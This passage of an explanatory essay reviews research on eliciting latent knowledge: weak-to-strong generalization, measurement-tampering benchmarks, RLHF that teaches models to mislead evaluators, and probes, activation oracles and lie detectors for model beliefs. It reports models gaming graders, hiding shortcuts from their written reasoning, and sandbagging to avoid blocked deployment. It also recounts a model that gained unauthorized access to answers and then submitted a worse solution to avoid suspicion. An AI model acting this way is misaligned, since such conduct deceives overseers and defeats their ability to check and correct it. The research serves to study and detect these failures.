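Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) came close to testing the baseline strategy in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They gave language models correct answers to easy questions and tested them on hard ones. In a set of school science questions, the easy ones were for grades 3 to 5 and the hard ones for grade 8. In another set, the easy questions came from high school and the hard ones from college. In a set of arithmetic word problems, the easy ones took two or three steps and the hard ones six to eleven. The main model was Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They gave some versions only eight or ten examples in the prompt and trained others further.

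The researchers compared each model with one that had learned from hard questions and one that had seen no examples at all. All three took the same hard test, and the measure was

(easy − none) / (hard − none),

where each word stands for a score on that test. Suppose a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones. Easy examples then provide 80% of the benefit of hard ones. In the actual experiments the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. It held up for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and for several definitions of difficulty, though it could start to fall when the test questions were much harder than the training questions.

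Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out what the model already knows, however hard the question is. A direct translator would behave like this, but a simulation of someone who knew only third-grade science would fail the harder questions, as that person would.

But some people can answer college questions, and the models had been trained on what such people write, so a simulator of a well-informed person would also have passed. Only questions that well-informed people get wrong and the model gets right can distinguish the two reporters, and the tests contained none. Training may also have helped partly by teaching the models how to format their answers, which a model that already knows the answers can learn just as well from easy questions.

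The results do support one part of the baseline strategy. When hard questions cost more to label, or their labels contained more mistakes, training on easy examples could produce better scores on the hard test than training on hard ones. Developers may therefore lose little by training only on questions they can label reliably.

A few months earlier, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) had reported a less encouraging result in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They studied reward models, which learn from human feedback to score other models' answers, and built 69 pairs of training and test sets that deliberately differed in some way. By default, the reward models favoured answers that sounded like characters from internet text instead of learning to judge whether an answer followed the instructions. For example, models trained to judge answers to ordinary requests, such as one for a healthy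 grocery list, did badly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

This resembles Alexander's broken mirror, where the model repeats a superstition because people often write it. It is a kind of human simulation, but the simulated human isn't the evaluator, who might well have rejected the superstition. The ELK report considered two rules that fit the training data equally well, reporting the truth and reporting what the evaluator believes. These reward models learned a third rule that also fit the data.

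A lack of information doesn't seem to fully explain the reward models' poor generalization. Clymer and colleagues found that techniques for interpreting the models' internal representations generalized better than ordinary training, so those representations probably contained some of the relevant information. But even these techniques often failed to distinguish following instructions from other behaviour that tends to accompany it.

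The two studies conflict less than they appear to. On a college chemistry question, the correct answer is also what educated people write, so learning to sound like them does no harm. Clymer and colleagues deliberately looked for cases where familiar text and the desired behaviour differ, and hidden tampering would be such a case.

In OpenAI's 2026 experiment, good traits spread from health conversations to other subjects, which suggests that good behavior can generalize further than the reward models' results implied.

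### Mistaken labels

The easy-question experiments kept mistakes out of the labels as far as possible, while *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a model is trained on labels that contain them. A team at OpenAI trained a small language model on correct labels and had it label new questions, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels. The small model represented a human supervisor, and the strong one represented an AI that knows more than its supervisor.

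As a ceiling, they trained the same strong model on correct labels. The measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 trained on labels from a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 (a 2019 model) typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. A student that perfectly copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

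Suppose the supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, the ceiling model, trained on correct labels, gets 90 right, and the student gets 75. At most 60 of the student's correct answers can be on questions the supervisor also got right, so at least 15 are on questions the supervisor got wrong. The student therefore copied at most 25 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes. Some of those 25 may be errors the student would have made even with correct labels, since the ceiling model also gets ten questions wrong.

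Burns and colleagues also directly measured how often students agreed with their supervisors' errors. Larger students agreed with these errors less often than smaller students did, although both had trained on the same labels and the larger students had more capacity to memorize them.

Students did better still when the loss included an extra term that rewarded them for being confident in their own answers, even when those answers contradicted the label. With this term, GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80% of the gap on the language questions. In the invented example, the student would score 84 and copy at most 16 mistakes. No method worked in every setting, though, and recovery was particularly poor when the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer. Even full recovery on that task would have been little evidence of honesty, because the correct answer is whatever the human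 rater chose.

On the language questions, the students clearly did more than simulate their supervisor. This may not be evidence for the direct translator, because a student can also fail to copy a mistake when it can't predict it. GPT-4's training data contained a great deal about how people think and probably very little about how one particular small model goes wrong. Many of the small model's mistakes may therefore not have been learnable for the student, in the sense used in the 2026 proof. Burns and colleagues point out this weakness. Future models will probably represent human behaviour clearly, so imitating a human supervisor may be much easier than imitating a small model was here.

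The confidence term could also do harm with human supervisors, because it strengthens whichever answer the student already leans towards. If the clearest pattern in the data is what a person would believe, the student will become more confident in answering as that person would.

The mistakes also differed from those in the vault because people knew the correct answers, and GPT-4 had learned from people's writing. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made its knowledge artificially easy to draw out. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to draw out.

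*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used proofs and experiments on language models and simpler networks to examine how long this advantage lasts. In one setting, under certain assumptions, a strong student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. But the student will overfit to the weak labels if it is trained too much, and its performance is also limited by the quality of the teacher.

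That warning fits the bit-counting argument, in which mistaken labels gradually outweigh a bias towards honesty. A student might therefore answer better than its supervisor for a while but end up imitating it. Developers could stop training early, but they would need some correct answers to hard questions to know when to stop.

### Evaluators who can be fooled

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the SmartVault into a test that includes deliberate deception, which the small supervisor did not face. Each example is a short Python program with a vault that starts out holding a "Diamond". A protector and a robber each run some commands. The program then checks how shiny the vault's contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed description of the vault includes the word "Diamond".

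All the checks can pass even when the diamond is gone. In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector's commands have already changed the vault so that it always reports the right shine and prints the right description.

The language model first learns to predict the results of the checks. The researchers then try to turn it into a classifier that detects whether the diamond is really there. They have 5,000 trusted programs, in which the checks always agree with the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, the diamond is gone but all three checks pass. The researchers never give the classifier the true labels for the untrusted programs.

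Roger and colleagues score a classifier by how often it rates a random real diamond above a random fake one. A classifier that had only learned to predict the checks would score about 50%, because all three pass in both cases. Training a good classifier with the true labels was easy, so a low score doesn't mean the model couldn't understand the programs. Without those labels, the best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the maximum.

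A classifier that accepts the fakes behaves like a simulator of someone who trusts the three checks. Ignorance is a poor explanation, because the model gives the right answer when it is trained on the true labels. But people wrote every trick in the dataset from 76 templates, and a careful programmer could find the tampering by reading the code, so a simulator of that programmer would get a perfect score. The benchmark therefore resembles the strategy in which an operator plans a trick and labels the scene, and it can't be used to test what happens with a trick that nobody understands.

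Each example in another of the datasets is a story about an AI that has to make a certain profit and may plan to deceive its auditor. GPT-4 predicts what the auditor would find and also decides whether the company really made the profit, so even the labels treated as true are GPT-4's judgments.

Roger and colleagues built the tampering into their data by hand. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether ordinary training would lead a model to mislead people without anyone designing it to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict people's judgments, then trains a language model to earn high rewards from it.

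The researchers used open models with 7 billion parameters for two tasks. One was to answer a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for one. The other was to write a program. The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program. They earned more for being right and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

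| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

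Approval went up in all three cases while correctness barely changed. With the first reward, the evaluators were wrong more often than chance. They did not put in less effort. The students judging programs spent slightly longer on each one after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

The models had become better at making wrong answers look right. When defending a wrong answer, they contradicted themselves less and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. They wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the errors that people look for first. Some wrong programs passed every one of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although training had never used those tests. One program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official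 tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues trained further models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more correct, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was the main cause. This control also shows that the original models could have improved, but not that a model knew a particular answer was wrong when it argued for it. The models were small and the passages long, so in many cases the model probably didn't know. A habit of writing consistently and confidently could also explain much of the effect on the questions.

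The models Wen and colleagues trained resemble Christiano's instrumental policy more than a human simulator, because they produced arguments that changed what people concluded. The reward also favoured misleading output, so inductive bias did not have to decide between equally rewarded policies. Evaluators had three minutes with a long passage, which made mistakes almost certain, so the study shows what training does when evaluators make mistakes.

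### Following the grader

Researchers can tell an instrumental policy from a fixed habit by changing what the model believes about its grader. Højmark and colleagues did this with their invented documents about OpenAI's grader and leaders. The late version of o3 broke its promise to a supervisor 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

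The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was trained on any documents. Believing that the grader wanted honesty was what changed its behaviour. The early version became more honest after training on either set of documents, perhaps because both sets often mention promises and honesty. Comparing the two copies with each other, and not just with the original, helps remove this general effect.

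The team also tried preferences with no moral content. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that the developers preferred single ones, while a second copy learned the reverse. Across three such preferences and 14 coding tests, o3 on average followed the grader's preference more as its training went on. Its choices changed much less during training when the documents described conflicts between users and developers, or between either of them and European law. A separate experiment compared an open OpenAI model with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 in the one that cheated.

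The model that broke its promise often discussed the conflict in its written reasoning first, so ignorance doesn't explain these results well. Because the two copies differed only in which side wanted what, a habit of style doesn't explain them either. The experiment is the clearest evidence of a model that tracks its grader. A human simulator whose inference was already fixed would not have changed its answers this way. But the experiment measured the models' actions, not their reports about facts that nobody could check, and these versions of o3 had no safety training.

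Other models also show signs of grader-tracking. Højmark and colleagues recount an incident from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was predicting what an evaluator would believe, as a human simulator does, but used that prediction to avoid getting caught.

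Newer models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating would be real progress against the instrumental policy, but it would be weaker evidence of progress against the human simulator, which can pass any test where the evaluator knows the right answer.

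### Training pressure on written reasoning

Models often reason in writing before they answer, and developers read this reasoning to find out what the model is doing. In October 2026 Google published an analysis of a small training run, not part of any released model, that had put direct pressure on the written reasoning. The analysis measured how often the model took shortcuts to raise its score and how often it mentioned them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

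During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

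Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and this number rose by 26%, as the signs of shortcuts did. The number it took without mentioning them would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it discussed openly would have fallen from 888 to about 801. Anyone who counted only the mentions would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

As with the flattering comments on stories, inductive bias may not be needed to explain what the model learned, because it probably scored better by staying silent than by being candid. It may have learned to avoid certain words, as a writer picks up a house style, without deliberately hiding anything. The effect on a developer who relies on the reasoning is the same either way. The run suggests that if an evaluator scores a model on what its account of itself contains, that account may soon become less accurate.

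### Training models to confess

If pressure on a model's reasoning can make it disclose less about its shortcuts, a reward for admitting them might have the opposite effect. OpenAI has tried this. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a model does a task and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A judge rewards this confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the model's reward for the task.

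The judge can make mistakes too, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be the easiest way to earn the reward, because a model that has cheated can point to exactly how it did so. If the judge accepts a false denial half the time and an honest confession 90% of the time, confessing earns more on average, so a model that looks for the highest reward will confess.

One test of this used a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, for example a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence whatever its real length, and during training the judge got worse at detecting answers that broke the rules. But the accuracy of the model's confessions, which the same judge scored, rose to nearly 100%. In one confession, the model wrote that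 it had labelled the sentences with word counts it hadn't met.

A reporter that repeated what this judge would conclude from the letter alone would have reported that the letter followed the rules. The confessions reported that it broke them, which is evidence against the simplest kind of evaluation simulator. This evidence doesn't rule out a simulator of a judge who has read the confession and knows where to look, since that judge would also conclude that the letter broke the rules.

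A model could also learn to confess whether or not it had done anything wrong. To check for this, Barak and colleagues used a separate judge to sort confessions from before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it considerably more likely to say so and to admit that it had therefore failed an objective. Training made little difference when the model hadn't misbehaved, whereas indiscriminate confessing would have increased admissions there too.

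The method worked less well on a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model had been warned that a score above 50% would stop developers from deploying it. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. A judge can check wrong answers much more easily than a motive. The original experiments also found that failures to confess were more common when models had broken an instruction through confusion than when they had done it on purpose. Rewarding honesty can't fix most of those failures, because the model hasn't noticed its mistake.

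Researchers can also separate ignorance from dishonesty by checking whether a model's answer changes under pressure. Anthropic did this with scenarios from MASK, a benchmark that asks a model a factual question in a neutral setting and then again under pressure. In one scenario, the model plays a family's publicist and faces a question about a relative's criminal conviction. If the model acknowledged the conviction in the neutral setting but denies it as the publicist, it can't be ignorant of the fact. This test would miss a human simulator, which would give the same wrong answer about the diamond in both settings.

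Confession training doesn't require the judge to know the correct answer in advance, so developers can use it throughout a model's training and not only on specially prepared tests. But it depends on the judge recognizing a true confession. Suppose the vault's AI has used the transistor effect to corrupt the camera's memory. To use invented numbers, the judge might believe a full explanation 30% of the time, because it sounds far-fetched and nobody can check it. If the AI says that it protected the diamond, the judge looks at the footage and believes it 95% of the time. Confessing is then the worse strategy, so further training would teach the AI to deny the theft.

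## Can a model's own beliefs be found inside it?

Developers wouldn't need a judge of confessions if they could read an AI's beliefs from its internal activity instead of training it to report them. But that requires the AI to have beliefs, and some researchers doubt that language models do. Developers would also need a way to distinguish the AI's beliefs from everything else it represents, including what people believe.

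### Signs of knowledge

Christiano and colleagues don't expect a formal definition of knowledge until someone solves ELK. In the meantime, they list signs of knowledge, and a breaker's example should have as many of them as possible.

The most demanding signs concern the AI's computation. The fact in question should matter to the AI's original task, so that the right output would change if the fact were different. Some feature of the computation should reliably track the fact, and this tracking should improve the AI's performance on the task. The feature should also have helped in this particular case, so that the AI's output fits the real world better than it would fit a world in which the AI's answer was true.

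Suppose one of the predictor's variables tracks whether an action has shorted out the camera's wire. When the wire is shorted, the camera shows a stored picture whose shadows are slightly wrong in the afternoon, and the predictor uses the variable to forecast those shadows. But the reporter says that the camera is working. This case has all the signs, since the forecast of wrong shadows would have been a mistake if the camera were working. The last sign would be weaker if the stored picture were flawless, because the same forecast would then be right whether or not the camera was working.

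Christiano and colleagues offer these signs as evidence but don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary network. They can also imagine a case in which every sign is present but the AI still doesn't really know. Neither problem prevents their own work, because a breaker can stipulate what the predictor has worked out, whereas an experimenter with a real network has to find it.

### Standards for a belief

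The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject the argument that a language model can't know anything because all it does is predict the next word. They say this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system works. Evolution favoured people who had more descendants, and people came to track the truth, at least some of the time, because doing so helped. A language model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text, but they consider it an open question whether any model does.

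Their own doubts are about the methods. You can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which one would earn them a dollar if it happened. A language model can't collect the dollar, and the offer may not affect its choice. But researchers can read and change any number inside a model, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking inside the model for a representation of truth that it uses in producing its text.

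Researchers usually look for a model's beliefs with a probe. A probe is a small separate model that reads activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. It might use only these numbers to output the probability that a statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

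Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to be right. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements to a set of common facts, and the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated statements. The probes had learned something that matched the truth only on the original kind of sentence, so their earlier accuracy was little evidence that they had found the model's beliefs.

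Researchers can easily add negations, but other coincidences are harder to remove. Test statements have to be settled and uncontroversial, so the true ones are usually also things that most Westerners believe, scientists accept and anyone can look up. The SmartVault's developers have the same problem when they train only on scenes that people understand.

Coherence means that the representation obeys the rules of logic and probability and doesn't depend on wording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same probability as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check for coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

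Uniformity means the same way of reading the representation works for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true statements from false ones can differ even between positive and negated statements about cities.

Use means that the model relies on the representation. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Researchers could alter its activations so that it represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, then check whether it recommends a newspaper instead. Such tests are generally hard to interpret, because a deceptive model also benefits from true beliefs, and nobody knows enough about how models produce text to predict what an edit should do.

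A representation of what a well-informed person would believe could do well on all four standards. It is accurate wherever people are right, and about as coherent as their beliefs. It also covers every subject and is constantly useful to a model that predicts human writing. Editing it might still distinguish it from the model's own belief. In the vault example, changing the predictor's belief about the diamond should change its forecast for a pressure plate under the diamond, while changing its representation of what a guard believes should mainly affect its forecast of what the guard says and does.

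### A search for consistency

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a model's representation of truth without labels. Such a method would be valuable for ELK because nobody can label the scenes that matter most.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two statements from it, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". The language model processes both, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". The loss on each question is

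[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when either probability is zero, which stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

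The last two rows have the same loss, so the method can't distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects falsehood. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result. They suggest that researchers could determine which kind a probe is without labels by using statements joined with "and".

Burns and colleagues argue that few features besides truth are likely to have this structure. For instance, a probe for whether a text mentions an animal would give both statements about cats the same value, so its loss would be high.

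"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of six models on ten datasets, with questions on subjects including film reviews, news topics and common sense. The averages exclude one model because it had trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, probes trained without labels were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment to balance the two options. Probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so the models' activations contained a good deal of information that the unlabelled probes missed.

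In another test, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This didn't mislead most of the models, but the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of the probe on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the kind of result ELK needs, because the probe stayed accurate while the model's own answers got worse. The researchers didn't use the correct answers in the search itself, but they needed them to score the probes and to choose the direction.

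### Other features that pass the same test

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the consistency loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let the probe give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. The loss is then zero on every question. The animal feature alone doesn't give zero loss, but a probe that combines it with the "Yes" or "No" at the end does.

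They also proved that, under a corrected version of the loss, any probe can be changed to give whatever answers you like without changing its loss. Wherever the probe gives an answer you don't want, you replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them or that they can be as simple as the probe Burns and colleagues used. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that inductive bias determines which probe training finds. The same problem arises in the SmartVault, where the loss doesn't distinguish between the two reporters.

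An experiment with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, tested what probes learn in practice. Either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, chance level, and many of the probes instead detected the added word perfectly. Two simpler methods that look for the largest differences or clusters in the activations also found the word.

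In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and included her opinion of the review, positive or negative at random. The probes mostly detected Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes might not represent her beliefs. They could be detecting only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

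Another test avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being tested. In the prompt's examples, she named the topic of each text correctly unless it was a company. She answered wrongly for companies because she disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the consistency probes gave the wrong answer she would have given. These probes were still accurate on other topics, and they differed from the successful ones only in their random starting values. The two simpler methods usually gave the right answer in this test.

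This is the human-simulator problem in another form, because a person's beliefs are roughly consistent too. Someone who has seen the faked footage gives "the diamond is safe" a high probability and "the diamond is gone" a low one, so a probe that reads this person's beliefs from the predictor has almost no loss. Extra consistency conditions won't exclude the probe if the person's beliefs also satisfy them. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated label-free methods to have the same problem.

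Burns suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and then compare to find the model's own beliefs. A short list would help the vault's owner even if researchers couldn't identify those beliefs, since the owner could reject any plan for which the features gave conflicting answers. Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be long, because representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. If one feature represents the beliefs of people who suspect a conspiracy behind everything, the owner would have to reject every plan.

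The experimenters could tell whether the probes had found the correct answer or Alice's opinion because they knew both. In the vault, nobody would have a list of the tampered scenes to compare with the probe's answers.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model keeps a representation of the truth when its training rewards a false answer. They trained models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 34 + 25 Alice accepts 59 and Bob accepts 69. In another, Bob thinks the largest city in a region is always its capital. Using eight base models and 12 datasets, they produced 96 quirky models.

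They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions to predict whether she would call a statement true, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This resembles the baseline strategy of training on easy questions and hoping for honesty on hard ones. On Alice's prompts, a probe can do equally well by detecting what is true or what the model is about to say, so only Bob's prompts can show which it has learned.

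Mallen and colleagues scored probes by how often they rated a random true statement above a random false one. On the hard questions, probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored an average of 0.53, and probes trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method for transferring from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Recovery was 89% when the questions were no harder than the training questions. On hard questions, the best method recovered 92% of the gap for the dataset on review sentiment but only 40% for the one on science questions.

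The layer also mattered. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth whichever name was in the prompt, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output, repeating Bob's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on the training questions as at the best layer. Developers can apply this rule without knowing the answers to the hard questions.

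Consistency search recovered 54% on the hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones. It rarely switched to matching Bob's answers, but it often wasn't very accurate even on Alice's questions. Recovery fell to 15% when the researchers trained it on all the data, although being able to do so is supposed to be the advantage of a method that doesn't need labels.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can represent the truth while giving a false answer. However, the researchers knew the truth throughout, and the models had learned Alice's correct answers during training. Mallen and colleagues explain that they couldn't use questions that baffle experts, because they would have had no known answers to score the probes against. Alice is also always right, as a sufficiently well-informed person would be, so a probe that detects what such a person would say would do as well as one that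 detects the truth.

Mallen and colleagues also point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a set of tampered scenes fools every evaluator, and a probe detects 60% of them with few false alarms. The probe is far from reliable, but the owner can use it to catch tampering that every evaluator would miss.

### Asking another model to read the activations

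A probe usually answers one kind of question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. These models, called activation oracles, are much like the reporter in the SmartVault. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will interpret. The researchers insert the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and put a question after them.

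The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the studied model had received, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The rest were requests for the words just before or after a passage. The researchers could check the answers to all three kinds.

The oracles were tested on models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models play the game Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word without saying it. Others assume that the user is a man, or that the user is a woman, but deny knowing the user's gender. A third kind follows encoded instructions in the prompt without revealing them. The oracles had never been trained on activations from models with secrets.

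The oracles beat the best earlier interpretability methods on all three kinds of secret, with 59% accuracy against 52% on the encoded instructions and 21% against 4% on the Taboo words. But on one of the three, a method that didn't look inside the model did better than the oracle, by getting the model to complete a phrase such as "The secret is".

An accuracy of 21% also means that nearly four out of five answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracles often guess because they were not trained to express uncertainty. The researchers could count these mistakes because they knew the secret words. An owner who asked an oracle about hidden tampering would get an equally confident answer, but would have no known answer to check it against.

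An oracle can also do well without reading any beliefs. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes "text inversion", in which an oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and answers from that text. A human simulator does something very similar with the vault's predictor, but it reconstructs footage instead of text.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether their oracles could do more than this. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them prompts containing only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracles had to answer questions about facts that weren't in the prompt, such as Maria's favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. So the oracles recovered a little of what the models had learned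 in training. The open models may not have stored the information well, since they answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* suggests training oracles on better conversations, text that the studied model wrote, and activations from several layers and positions at once. According to the paper, the largest improvement will probably come from replacing the task of predicting nearby words. That task directly rewards an oracle for reconstructing text, so a good replacement might also make text inversion less likely.

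### Whether trained liars believe otherwise

Researchers who plant a secret know what they trained a model to hide, but not necessarily what it believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive or keep secrets, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. A lie detector that fails on such a model may have failed because the model wasn't lying.

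They therefore built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could check. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning mentions the belief. One of them believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine form of the verb. If the user asks it directly about their gender, it reasons that it knows the answer but should deny knowing, and then says it has no information. These models applied their assumption about the user's gender to new tasks much more reliably than earlier models with the same secret, including those of Cywiński and colleagues.

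Cooney and colleagues tested two kinds of probe, along with a classifier based on the probabilities a model gives to possible answers and a judge, which is a separate language model that reads the written reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.50. When the researchers instructed models to lie, before training them to do so, the probes and the classifier had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. After the training, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The judge scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had deliberately built models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

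They conclude that detectors might still be useful as one part of an audit, but can't yet support a confident claim about what a model believes, and the vault's owner needs something close to that.

More capable models were easier to catch when the researchers had simply told them to lie. This is encouraging, but the researchers had kept only trivia questions that each model answered correctly when it wasn't asked to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts labelled by a similar rule, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise gets right. Like the MASK scenarios, this rule misses a human simulator, so a detector trained on such labels is given no examples of the failure that ELK is about.

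A detector may also stop working if training teaches the model to evade it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for reading knowledge that a model won't reveal, and reports training a model to evade it. The paper recommends using the method alongside other checks. Developers who rewarded a model for passing such a test would in effect be adding another evaluator, which the model could also learn to satisfy.

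Cooney and colleagues describe a circular problem that better detectors won't solve. To show that a model has a hidden belief, researchers must first detect the belief. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can already uncover, which excludes any model whose hidden belief leaves no detectable sign.

The French translation suggests a partial way around this, because the hidden belief affected a task in which the model wasn't trying to hide it. Christiano and colleagues rely on the same kind of evidence when they take a predictor's forecasts of the visible consequences of tampering as a sign that it knows about the tampering. Anyone who knows French can tell from a feminine verb form that the speaker is female, but the wrong shadows in the vault are informative only to someone who knows they mean the camera is showing a stored picture.
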